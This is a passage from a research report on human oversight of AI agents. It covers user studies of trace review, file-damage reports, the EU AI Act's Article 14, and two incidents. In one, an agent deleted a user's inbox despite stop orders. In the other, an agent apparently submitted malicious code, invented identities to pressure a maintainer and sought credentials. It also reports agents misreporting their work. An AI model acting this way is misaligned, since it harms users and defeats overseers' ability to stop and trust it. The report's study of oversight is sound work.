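For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement highlighted the text and screenshots that supported it. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

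Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found an error (seconds) | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
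| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g includes a correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. For two separate sets of judgements, the formula is:

g = (difference between the averages / pooled standard deviation) × (1 − 3 / (4·(n − 2) − 1))

Here n is the total number of judgements. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new interface. Dividing this difference by the pooled standard deviation of 1.34 gives 0.88. There were 22 such judgements, so the small-sample correction is 0.96 and g is about 0.85. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

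The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 errors (54%) whether they used the ordinary trace or the new interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from a drop in false vetoes. People rejected two correct answers (8%) with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

The new interface also made people's confidence less informative. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer rated their confidence at 5.05 on average when it was right and 3.64 when it was wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. Getting a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure would have caught some of the missed errors with the ordinary trace, but probably few with the new interface.

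Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the green ticks may be partly to blame. They based the ticks on the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly reported somewhere in that long text that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick, which made the claim look as if it had been checked.

### What twelve people can show

The study was too small to show that the interface had no effect on accuracy. If we treat the judgements as independent, the true catch rates of the two displays could differ by about 28 percentage points in either direction. The interval for the time to find an error runs from about 95 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower, and the interval for confidence barely excludes zero. An experiment in which 12 people try both displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations of the individual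 differences. A smaller improvement could still be valuable to a firm that reviews thousands of answers.

The time and confidence results also cover only the errors that people caught or missed, and these may have come from different tasks with each display. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays that would appear in everyday use, when people check less thoroughly.

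Small samples are more useful for showing how errors happen than for estimating the harm they cause. Even without a comparison group, the first study showed that people can read a trace and miss an invented price. Participants' higher confidence when they missed errors is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it is not yet a reliable estimate of harm.

### Live pages and clearer traces

Zhang and colleagues tried to make independent evidence easier to use. Their system, HANSEL, opens the web pages the agent based its answer on, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. With HANSEL, the user can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

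Fourteen people checked eight answers each, four with HANSEL and four with ordinary links to the sources. They could see the agent's steps in both cases. Correct submissions took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds with links. Accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% with links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the right one 19 times out of 28 with HANSEL and 17 with links.

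As with Magentic-UI, people using HANSEL worked faster but were not clearly more accurate. People given ordinary links often repeated the agent's search in their own browser, which took longer but usually worked. HANSEL shows only pages the agent visited, so it can't reveal a better source that the agent never opened. A language model chooses the pages, and in a separate test it missed about 14% of the relevant ones.

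A clearer display improved accuracy in an experiment by Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026). *From Watching to Steering* describes their test of VibeTrace, which shows a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten traces, such as where an error had occurred. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% of the questions correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with an ordinary log.

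The VibeTrace participants were asked where an error was, so they already knew there was one. The Magentic-UI participants, like an operator deciding whether to accept a result, had no such hint and first had to suspect that something was wrong. This may be why a clearer display improved accuracy in the VibeTrace experiment but made little difference in the Magentic-UI one.

### Code that passes its checks

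To see when people become suspicious, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

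People readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One silent defect was in a program that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not have exposed this. Entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have, because the program would have returned $50 instead of zero.

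The researchers traced how far people got with each silent defect.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without following this sequence. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone did some checking, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, people had the evidence in front of them but did not recognise what it meant.

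In the activity logs, people did not appear noticeably more careful when the code had silent defects. They typed and moved the mouse about as much as they did with correct code, after adjusting for the difference in task time. When people fixed a silent defect, they spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

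Eye movements did not reliably show whether someone had fixed a silent defect. Across all the silent defects, people's eyes paused on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect, but the pattern was reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Heart rate and breathing did not differ reliably between fixed and missed defects either. An employer could not use these measures to tell whether someone was reviewing properly, and counting clicks or keystrokes could penalise people who stop to think.

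A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect could be much weaker than it looks. Overall, people fixed about 40% of silent defects both before and after they had seen a visible failure.

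The experiment also shows a limit of evidence that is independent of the agent's account. The automatic checks helped a great deal when they covered the fault. When they did not, a pass gave people little information about the remaining requirements, and some took it as proof that the code was correct. The defects also varied widely in difficulty. Fix rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% would change with a different set of faults.

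### Showing the effect instead of the command

People in these experiments judged finished work, but an operator answering a permission prompt has to judge what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging or leaking files or having a weakness that could let them do so. In 31 of them, one of the causes was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect on files. A short command can be as hard to judge as a long one, because a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

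In a harmless example from the paper, a user asks the coding agent Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo. Codex then asks for permission to run a script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement, and searches the file for both words. The permission prompt shows all of this as code. A prompt that showed the effect could instead read: "Change the first line of foo from 'hello' to 'replaced'. The second line stays the same. This file is outside your project folder."

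The last sentence matters because it specifies where the change will happen, which a user could easily miss in the code. Codex also offered to stop asking about the editing command it had used. Accepting would have let it make any similar edit to other files without asking, so a clear prompt should explain this effect too.

The reports show why an agent's account of its own actions may not be enough. Among those that recorded the agent's reaction to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. The reports can't show how often prompts mislead people in everyday use, because users are more likely to post about an agent that has done damage.

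Mittal, Neville and colleagues found the same problem in Reddit posts (*Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026). Of the 6,623 failures they identified, 10.3% involved an agent misreporting what it had done. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure. The kinds these users considered most serious were generally the ones they expected to be hardest to notice.

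### Which information have people tested?

Researchers have tested showing human reviewers the agent's own account of its work, in forms such as full traces, flowcharts and checklists. They have also tested independent evidence, such as screenshots, live web pages and automatic checks. Some of these displays saved time, but in experiments where people judged a whole result, none clearly raised the share of hidden errors they caught.

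Much less research has tested showing operators the predicted effect of an action. YoloFS, a file system built by the team that did the file-damage analysis, lets a command run but holds back its changes. The user can look at the changed files and then keep or discard the changes. This is more reliable than asking the agent for a prediction, because the user sees what the command actually did.

In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, Claude Code used YoloFS to see what each command had changed. It undid the damage by itself in eight tasks and accepted the changes as a normal part of the task in the other three. YoloFS still held those changes back so that a user could reject them, but the experiment included no human reviewers. In a separate test of 112 routine tasks, a program answered the permission requests. There were 0.4 requests per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 for Claude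 Code alone. Fewer requests might reduce habituation, but the test doesn't show whether people would judge them better.

Mittal and colleagues propose similar previews, or "dry runs", that would show users the expected result of a whole task before the agent starts. They also suggest that agents provide screenshots or short video replays afterwards, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's report. They did not test either proposal.

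Even with an accurate preview, the operator still has to decide whether the change is wanted. In one of the three tasks where Claude Code accepted the damage, a script copied a program's source files to another folder and then deleted the originals. Claude Code noticed the deletion but took it for a normal step. A person might make the same mistake unless they knew the originals had to stay.

A preview of this kind also doesn't help when the harm comes from reading a file, because discarding the changes can't make a password secret again. YoloFS therefore requires the user's approval before an agent opens sensitive files, and the request shows the file's name instead of the command.

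## Two incidents: an ignored stop order and a rejected code change

Missing the agent's error had few consequences in the experiments on traces, but in two incidents in 2026, people had to stop agents that were acting on a real inbox and a real software project.

### A stop order from a phone

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took orders by chat. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, and she had come to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February she gave it access to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

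Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about what happened next, with a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she ordered it to stop three times, the last time in capital letters. The agent kept running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended all the processes on it.

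Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long task many agents replace the earlier text with a shorter summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she believes the summary left out her instruction to wait. If so, weeks of success with the small inbox could not have revealed the problem, because that inbox never triggered compaction.

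This would explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it carried on after three new orders. It may not have read new messages until it finished its current run of commands, but nobody has published logs that would show whether this happened.

### Instructed and enforced vetoes

Yue's veto was a sentence in the text that the model read. An instructed veto like this works only if the sentence is still there when the model chooses its next action and the model follows it. An enforced veto is part of a separate program. When the model issues a command to delete a message, the program holds the command until the operator approves it, so the message stays in the inbox even if the model loses or disregards the rule.

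Yan's prototype for permission rules is a program of this kind. It checks each call the agent makes to an outside service, then forwards it, blocks it or asks the user.

OpenClaw had an enforced option too. Its *Exec approvals* (2026), in a version dated two days before Willison's post, describes a "safety interlock" that lets a command run only if the policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, where required, the user approves it. But according to later documentation, OpenClaw's default for a single trusted user is to run commands without approval prompts. If the same default applied in February and Yue had kept it, no program was blocking the agent's commands.

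A stop order can also be either instructed or enforced. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw had a built-in "stop" command. None of her messages consisted of that word alone, so the software probably passed them to the model as ordinary text. About a day after her posts, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that also recognised "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that". Her 6:01 message would probably have stopped the agent if it had been running that version.

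The phrase still has to stand alone, presumably so that a request such as "stop including newsletters" doesn't end the task. This rule keeps false stops rare but can miss real ones. Yue's message at 6:02, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the phrases in the release notes. With a stop button, the operator wouldn't have to guess the right words.

An instructed veto can also fail for many actions at once. If a model told to wait still deletes one message in 1,000, and these lapses are independent, an inbox of 1,000 messages loses one on average. But if the instruction disappears during compaction, every later message is at risk. The Daily Star reports that Yue's agent afterwards admitted its mistake and wrote a new rule into its memory. That rule was another instruction, so it too depended on the model reading and following it.

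In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database, although the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this and other reported incidents offline and ran current models on them. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions.

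Most of the harm still occurred in the replications that tested restating the rule. In a separate test of defences, five models caused no harm when the user had to confirm the action. But the replications run automatically, so they presumably don't show how often a tired person would confirm. In Anthropic's tester study, the prompts were also enforced, and people still approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

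Text can protect against harm if it gives the model useful information. When the researchers followed each tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%.

### The rejected code change

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran tests in which agents attacked a simulated network. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

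In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 mistook a public software project for part of its task and submitted a change containing malicious code. An outsider's change is added only if a maintainer, who looks after the project, accepts it. The agent invented identities to vouch for its change and pressured the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

A Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026) reports that the maintainer had help from a stranger, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student who came across the change and warned publicly that it contained malware. Two accounts controlled by the agent replied in detail that he was wrong, and he began to doubt himself.

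Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The results confirmed his suspicion. The project's creator agreed and rejected the change "for security reasons".

The maintainer could refuse because the change had no effect until someone accepted it, and nothing forced a quick answer. The code was also public, so Demir could test it without relying on the agent's description. Counting opinions would have misled the maintainer, since two of the three accounts in the argument belonged to the agent.

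AISI still describes the margin between success and failure as narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than on a reliable technical barrier. Even an enforced veto fails if an agent can impersonate the person who holds it, and SC Media reports that this agent also tried to obtain login details that would have let it accept the change itself.

AISI's own staff had no chance to veto the change, because they had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour, acting from outside the model, much as Yue did when she ended the processes on her computer.

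AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. A follow-up for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested how the model responded to more information and to an explicit prohibition. The researchers summarised the record of the run up to the point where the agent was about to submit the change, edited the summary, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation.

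The model continued its attack in every sample when 16 edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. It continued in 3 of 25 samples when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack. The instruction made attacks much less frequent, but with so few samples the true failure rate could plausibly be from 4% to 30%. Yue's agent apparently lost its instruction during compaction, while Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even with the instruction in its summary. Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers would usually put such limits in the system prompt or the user's request rather than in a summary.

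### Why one refusal worked

| | Inbox | Code change |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | An instruction to the model | Only a maintainer could accept the change |
| If nobody responds | The deletions continue | The change stays out of the project |
| Time available | Minutes, while losses grow | No fixed deadline |
| Reversibility | Probably partial, because the messages went to the trash | Nothing to undo before acceptance; hard to undo once users install the code |
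| Independent information | Yue knew what she had asked for | Public code, a stranger's warning and an isolated test |

Yue saw at once that the agent was doing something wrong, so better information wouldn't have helped her much. She needed the agent to wait, or a stop that worked from her phone. The maintainer had time to decide but needed to find out whether the code was safe. The agent's campaign lasted about 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes. If the project had automatically accepted changes after a one-hour veto window, the malicious code might have gone in while Demir was still checking it.

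The two people's different expectations may have contributed to the different outcomes, along with the design of the veto. Yue had come to trust her agent, while a maintainer receives code from strangers and has reason to be suspicious.

Two incidents can't show how often agents ignore stop orders or how often maintainers catch malicious code. Publicly reported incidents are also a biased sample, because a stop order that works is rarely news and a malicious change that nobody notices can't be reported.

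AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is also not a general rate of misconduct. The agents had unusual freedom, and the runs were not independent because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. The evidence about the inbox comes mainly from Yue's own posts. Public accounts of such incidents often contain mistakes, and the team behind the replications corrected 76 of the 253 incident records it collected.

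### From approving to interrupting

Once the agent had lost her instruction, Yue could only interrupt it. Many experienced Claude Code users choose to rely on interruption. Users with around 750 sessions turn on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interruptions rise with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work between starting and stopping.

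Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step. But some of the increase would occur even if they watched no more closely, because users who switch to automatic approval can no longer reject a bad action at the prompt and have to interrupt the agent instead.

The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five or more a day. These users may have interrupted often from the start. The data also predate August's change of default, so these users had chosen automatic approval themselves.

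Interruptions don't measure the catch rate either, because users interrupt for various reasons. In 32% of cases, they interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

How much an interruption can save depends on how quickly the agent does damage. Suppose an agent is about to take N equally harmful actions at a rate of v per minute. The operator takes d minutes to notice, and the stop takes another s minutes to work. If a share u of the completed actions can be undone, the share of the loss that the operator can still avoid is

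r = 1 − (1−u)·v·(d+s) / N

provided that the agent has not finished before the stop takes effect. For example, an agent might start deleting 1,000 messages at 100 a minute. If the operator notices after two minutes and needs four more to reach the computer, the agent deletes 600 messages. With no way to restore them, r is 0.4. An immediate stop from the operator's phone would raise r to 0.8. With the slow stop but 90% of the deleted messages recoverable, r would be 0.94. At 1,000 deletions a minute, the agent would finish before the operator noticed.

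To interrupt an agent, the operator therefore needs to see its progress, which shortens d, and needs a working way to stop it, which shortens s. The agent's actions must also be slow enough or reversible enough for the operator to limit the damage. Seeing progress is harder during long tasks. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long, so operators need an alert when the agent begins something unexpected.

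Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for similar protections, namely agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

Interrupting an agent can't stop an action that takes effect immediately and can't be undone, such as sending an email. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions through its public API are irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions would need enforced approval for about four, few enough for an operator to review carefully. But the estimate comes from a model that judged each action separately, so it could miss the damage from hundreds of deletions that would each be easy to undo.

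## The European duty to allow an override, and the evidence for it

Summer Yue could stop her agent only by running to the computer it was on. European law will soon require a better way to stop some AI systems. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems used for recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The duty would normally cover an agent that shortlists job applicants, but not one that edits code or answers refund requests.

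### What Article 14 requires

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the company that supplies the system (the provider) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The table lists what those people must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and what the text leaves open.

| Overseers must be able to | What the text leaves open |
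|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | What brings an anomaly to their attention |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Whether awareness changes their decisions |
| Interpret the output correctly | What they see besides the output |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use it at all | Whether they can do so before the output takes effect |
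| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | How quickly the stop has to work |

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

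Article 14 requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person alone would catch 60% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, the two together would catch 84%. They would catch fewer if the same lookalikes fooled them both.

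None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The EU postponed the duties partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

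A firm probably can't avoid the rules by adding a person to the process. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. The guidelines would not bind the courts, though.

### Can people do what the law assumes?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that nearly all the evidence contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes.

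According to the documents that call for meaningful involvement, overseers should have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and be independent of its advice. Article 14 has similar aims. But Green argues that people with the authority to disagree often use it badly. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations, which should help people understand an algorithm, sometimes made them trust its wrong advice more. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, so making overseers aware of it may achieve little.

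Green's second objection is that such rules can make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to the operator. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green thinks shifting the blame this way would be harmful even if human oversight worked well.

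The final AI Act partly addresses the objection about flawed systems. It has separate requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after these requirements are applied. But Article 14 does not require providers or deployers to show that overseers catch errors.

Green would require that evidence before deployment. A government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm, given how trustworthy it is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned however accurate the system was. An agency that planned to rely on human oversight would test it in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the kind of staff who would use the algorithm. It would also have to plan how to monitor overrides after launch.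 The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without their approval.

This reverses the burden of proof, because oversight would count as ineffective until the agency showed otherwise. Laboratory testing is the weak point, because testers who know that nothing is at stake may be less careful than staff who make real decisions, and may also have less information.

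### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

The strongest evidence that staff can correct an algorithm comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied a real child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

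The county later found that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect information. Researchers could never ethically have shown staff wrong scores on purpose, but the fault did so by accident in some cases and not others, which created a natural experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on screen. They analyzed 11,802 reports in which staff were free to decide.

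| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All those labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Those labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Staff therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, compared with 34% of all "mandatory" labels. The 34% includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels must have been somewhat lower. If we count every rejection of a correct label as a false veto, the catch rate was 43% and the false veto rate was below 34%. The true false veto rate was probably lower still, because the score was only one consideration and a worker could have good reasons to reject a correct label.

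Staff handled scores that were too low better than scores that were too high. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, there was a clear difference only at the highest displayed scores.

Call workers did not have to rely on the score. They had the details of the call and could open the county's records, which showed a family's child-welfare history correctly even when the tool had miscalculated it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Suppose two families had a displayed score of 13, but the tool had missed several earlier investigations of one of them. A worker who opened the records would see those investigations and have a reason to act, even without suspecting a fault in the software.

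However, the fault did not affect families at random. A wrong zero changes a score only when the correct value isn't zero, so the affected families would have had more in their records. A worker who ignored the score and read only the records would also have investigated these families more often. Staff didn't ignore the tool altogether, since among reports with a correct score in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But the study can't show how often they noticed a doubtful score and deliberately overrode it.

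The recalculated scores may also reflect information added after the first call, since the adults' roles in a case can change and an investigation can put new facts in the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the software fault did.

The investigation outcomes are further evidence that the staff chose well. When a displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, more than half of the investigations led the agency to open a case, compared with 15% for other reports in that range. These outcomes cover only the families that staff investigated, so they can't show how many children staff wrongly left out.

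### Adjusting an estimate without knowing more

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested people who had no such extra information. They asked 292 participants, just over half of them ETH Zurich students, to predict American pupils' percentiles in a maths test, meaning the share of pupils who did worse. For each of 20 pupils, participants saw nine facts, such as the pupil's favourite subject and career plans.

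Participants chose whether to receive an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected the estimates so that the two never differed by more than two percentiles. A random group of 108 people had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it.

People who had to accept the model's estimate chose the model 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points, but it also raised the average error of the final predictions from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. People who could adjust were nevertheless more confident in their predictions.

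Participants were also slightly less likely to change the worst estimates. They adjusted 60% of those that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones. This need not mean they were careless, because they saw the same nine facts the model had used and so had little to add. If a pupil whose profile suggested an average result had done brilliantly, nothing on the screen would have shown it.

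Greater use of the model could not improve accuracy in this experiment, because the alternative was just as good. In practice, a right to adjust might persuade people to use a model that is better than their usual source. Suppose the usual source has an average error D percentiles higher than the model's, and adjustments add 0.6 percentiles to the error whichever source people choose. The net gain from allowing adjustments is then

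0.07·D − 0.6

This is positive only if D is more than about 8.6. The model's average error is 17.4 percentiles, so the usual source would have to be off by about 26 for the extra use to make up for the harm. A larger increase in use, or overseers with information the model lacks, would lower that threshold.

### What the averages add

Reviewers pool many experiments because individual results vary this much. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, all of which tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table compares its averages with those from the 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which shares almost no studies with the earlier review. The last column converts each average difference into the chance that a random result from the combination beats a random one from the comparison, assuming that both sets of results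 follow bell curves of equal width.

| Synthesis | People with AI compared with | Hedges' g | Chance that the combination does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People alone | +0.64 | 67% |
| 2024 | The better of the person or the AI alone | −0.23 | 44% |
| 2026 | People alone | +0.53 | 65% |
| 2026 | The better of the person or the AI alone | −0.35 | 40% |

The negative figures do not show that removing the overseer would help. Suppose an AI system is right 70% of the time, a person 85%, and the two together 80%. The pair is 5 points less accurate than the person alone, but removing the person would lower accuracy by 10 points. To judge an override, a regulator needs to compare the pair with the AI alone, and neither of the two averages provides that comparison.

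The second comparison is also slightly too strict, because the better performer in an experiment, human or AI, may have been partly lucky. If a person and an AI system are equally good, and each average comes from 50 independent results, choosing the higher average overstates true performance by about 0.08 standard deviations. This bias is too small to explain either of the negative averages.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, which seems to contradict Green. But explanations could produce such gains simply by leading people to follow an AI system that is usually right, while still making its errors harder to spot. These comparisons are exploratory because the experiments also differed in other ways.

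### From advice to acting agents

Most of this evidence is too old to show what AI can do now. The hotline used a statistical model in 2016 and 2017, Sele and Chugunova collected their data in 2021, and the 2024 review covered mostly older kinds of AI. The hotline study and the Zurich experiment also tested advice, where a person saw a recommendation and nothing happened until they decided. Their catch rates and error sizes therefore can't predict how well an operator would supervise an agent.

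Independent information probably does matter for overseeing agents too. Hotline staff could check the family's records, while participants in the Zurich experiment saw only what the model had already used. In the commercial field experiments, merchants' vetoes likewise helped most on new products, about which they had more information than the software. With agents, the student who exposed the malicious code change ran the code himself. An overseer who sees only the agent's own summary is more like the Zurich participants.

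Confidence is also a poor guide to performance in both settings. The option to adjust made people in Zurich more confident and less accurate. In Yan's study of permission rules, people felt equally in control whether they stopped much or little of the agent's overreach.

The right to disregard an output is less useful when the output is an action that may already have taken effect. Studies of advice also don't test the duty to provide a stop, because a system that only advises takes no action to stop. The workload differs too, since hotline staff made one considered decision about each report, while someone overseeing a coding agent may have to answer dozens of approval requests in an hour.

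Green's concern about blame applies even more strongly to agents that ask for approval, because every approval is recorded. If an agent caused damage, the firm could produce a log showing that a named employee had approved each step, even though the design of the prompts had made careful review unlikely.

### What a regulator could ask a deployer to measure

The number of overrides is the easiest figure to collect and one of the least informative. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that people using RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia, agree with it 96.8% of the time. Like the high approval rate among Claude Code users, this doesn't prove carelessness by itself, although it looks suspicious because only 18% of the tool's positive predictions are correct.

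How often overseers agree with a system does not show whether they catch its errors. If two firms each have 30 wrong outputs among 1,000, and overseers at each firm reject 30 outputs, both firms report 97% agreement, even if one firm's overseers reject exactly the wrong outputs and the other's choose at random and catch about one. Overseers could easily satisfy a rule that demanded more disagreement by making pointless overrides, yet Green found official guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing.

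A regulator could instead ask for the quantities that determine whether a check is useful.

| Quantity | How a deployer could measure it |
|---|---|
| How often the system is wrong (p) | Experts review a random sample of outputs, including ones that nobody questioned |
| Catch rate (h) | Managers plant known, harmless errors among ordinary cases, both early and late in a shift |
| False veto rate (f) | Experts count how many correct outputs in the random sample the overseers rejected |
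| Share of the loss still avoidable (r) | Staff run timed stop drills on a test copy, from wherever they would normally be |
| Share of requests answered in time (q) | The system's logs record when each request appeared and when someone replied |

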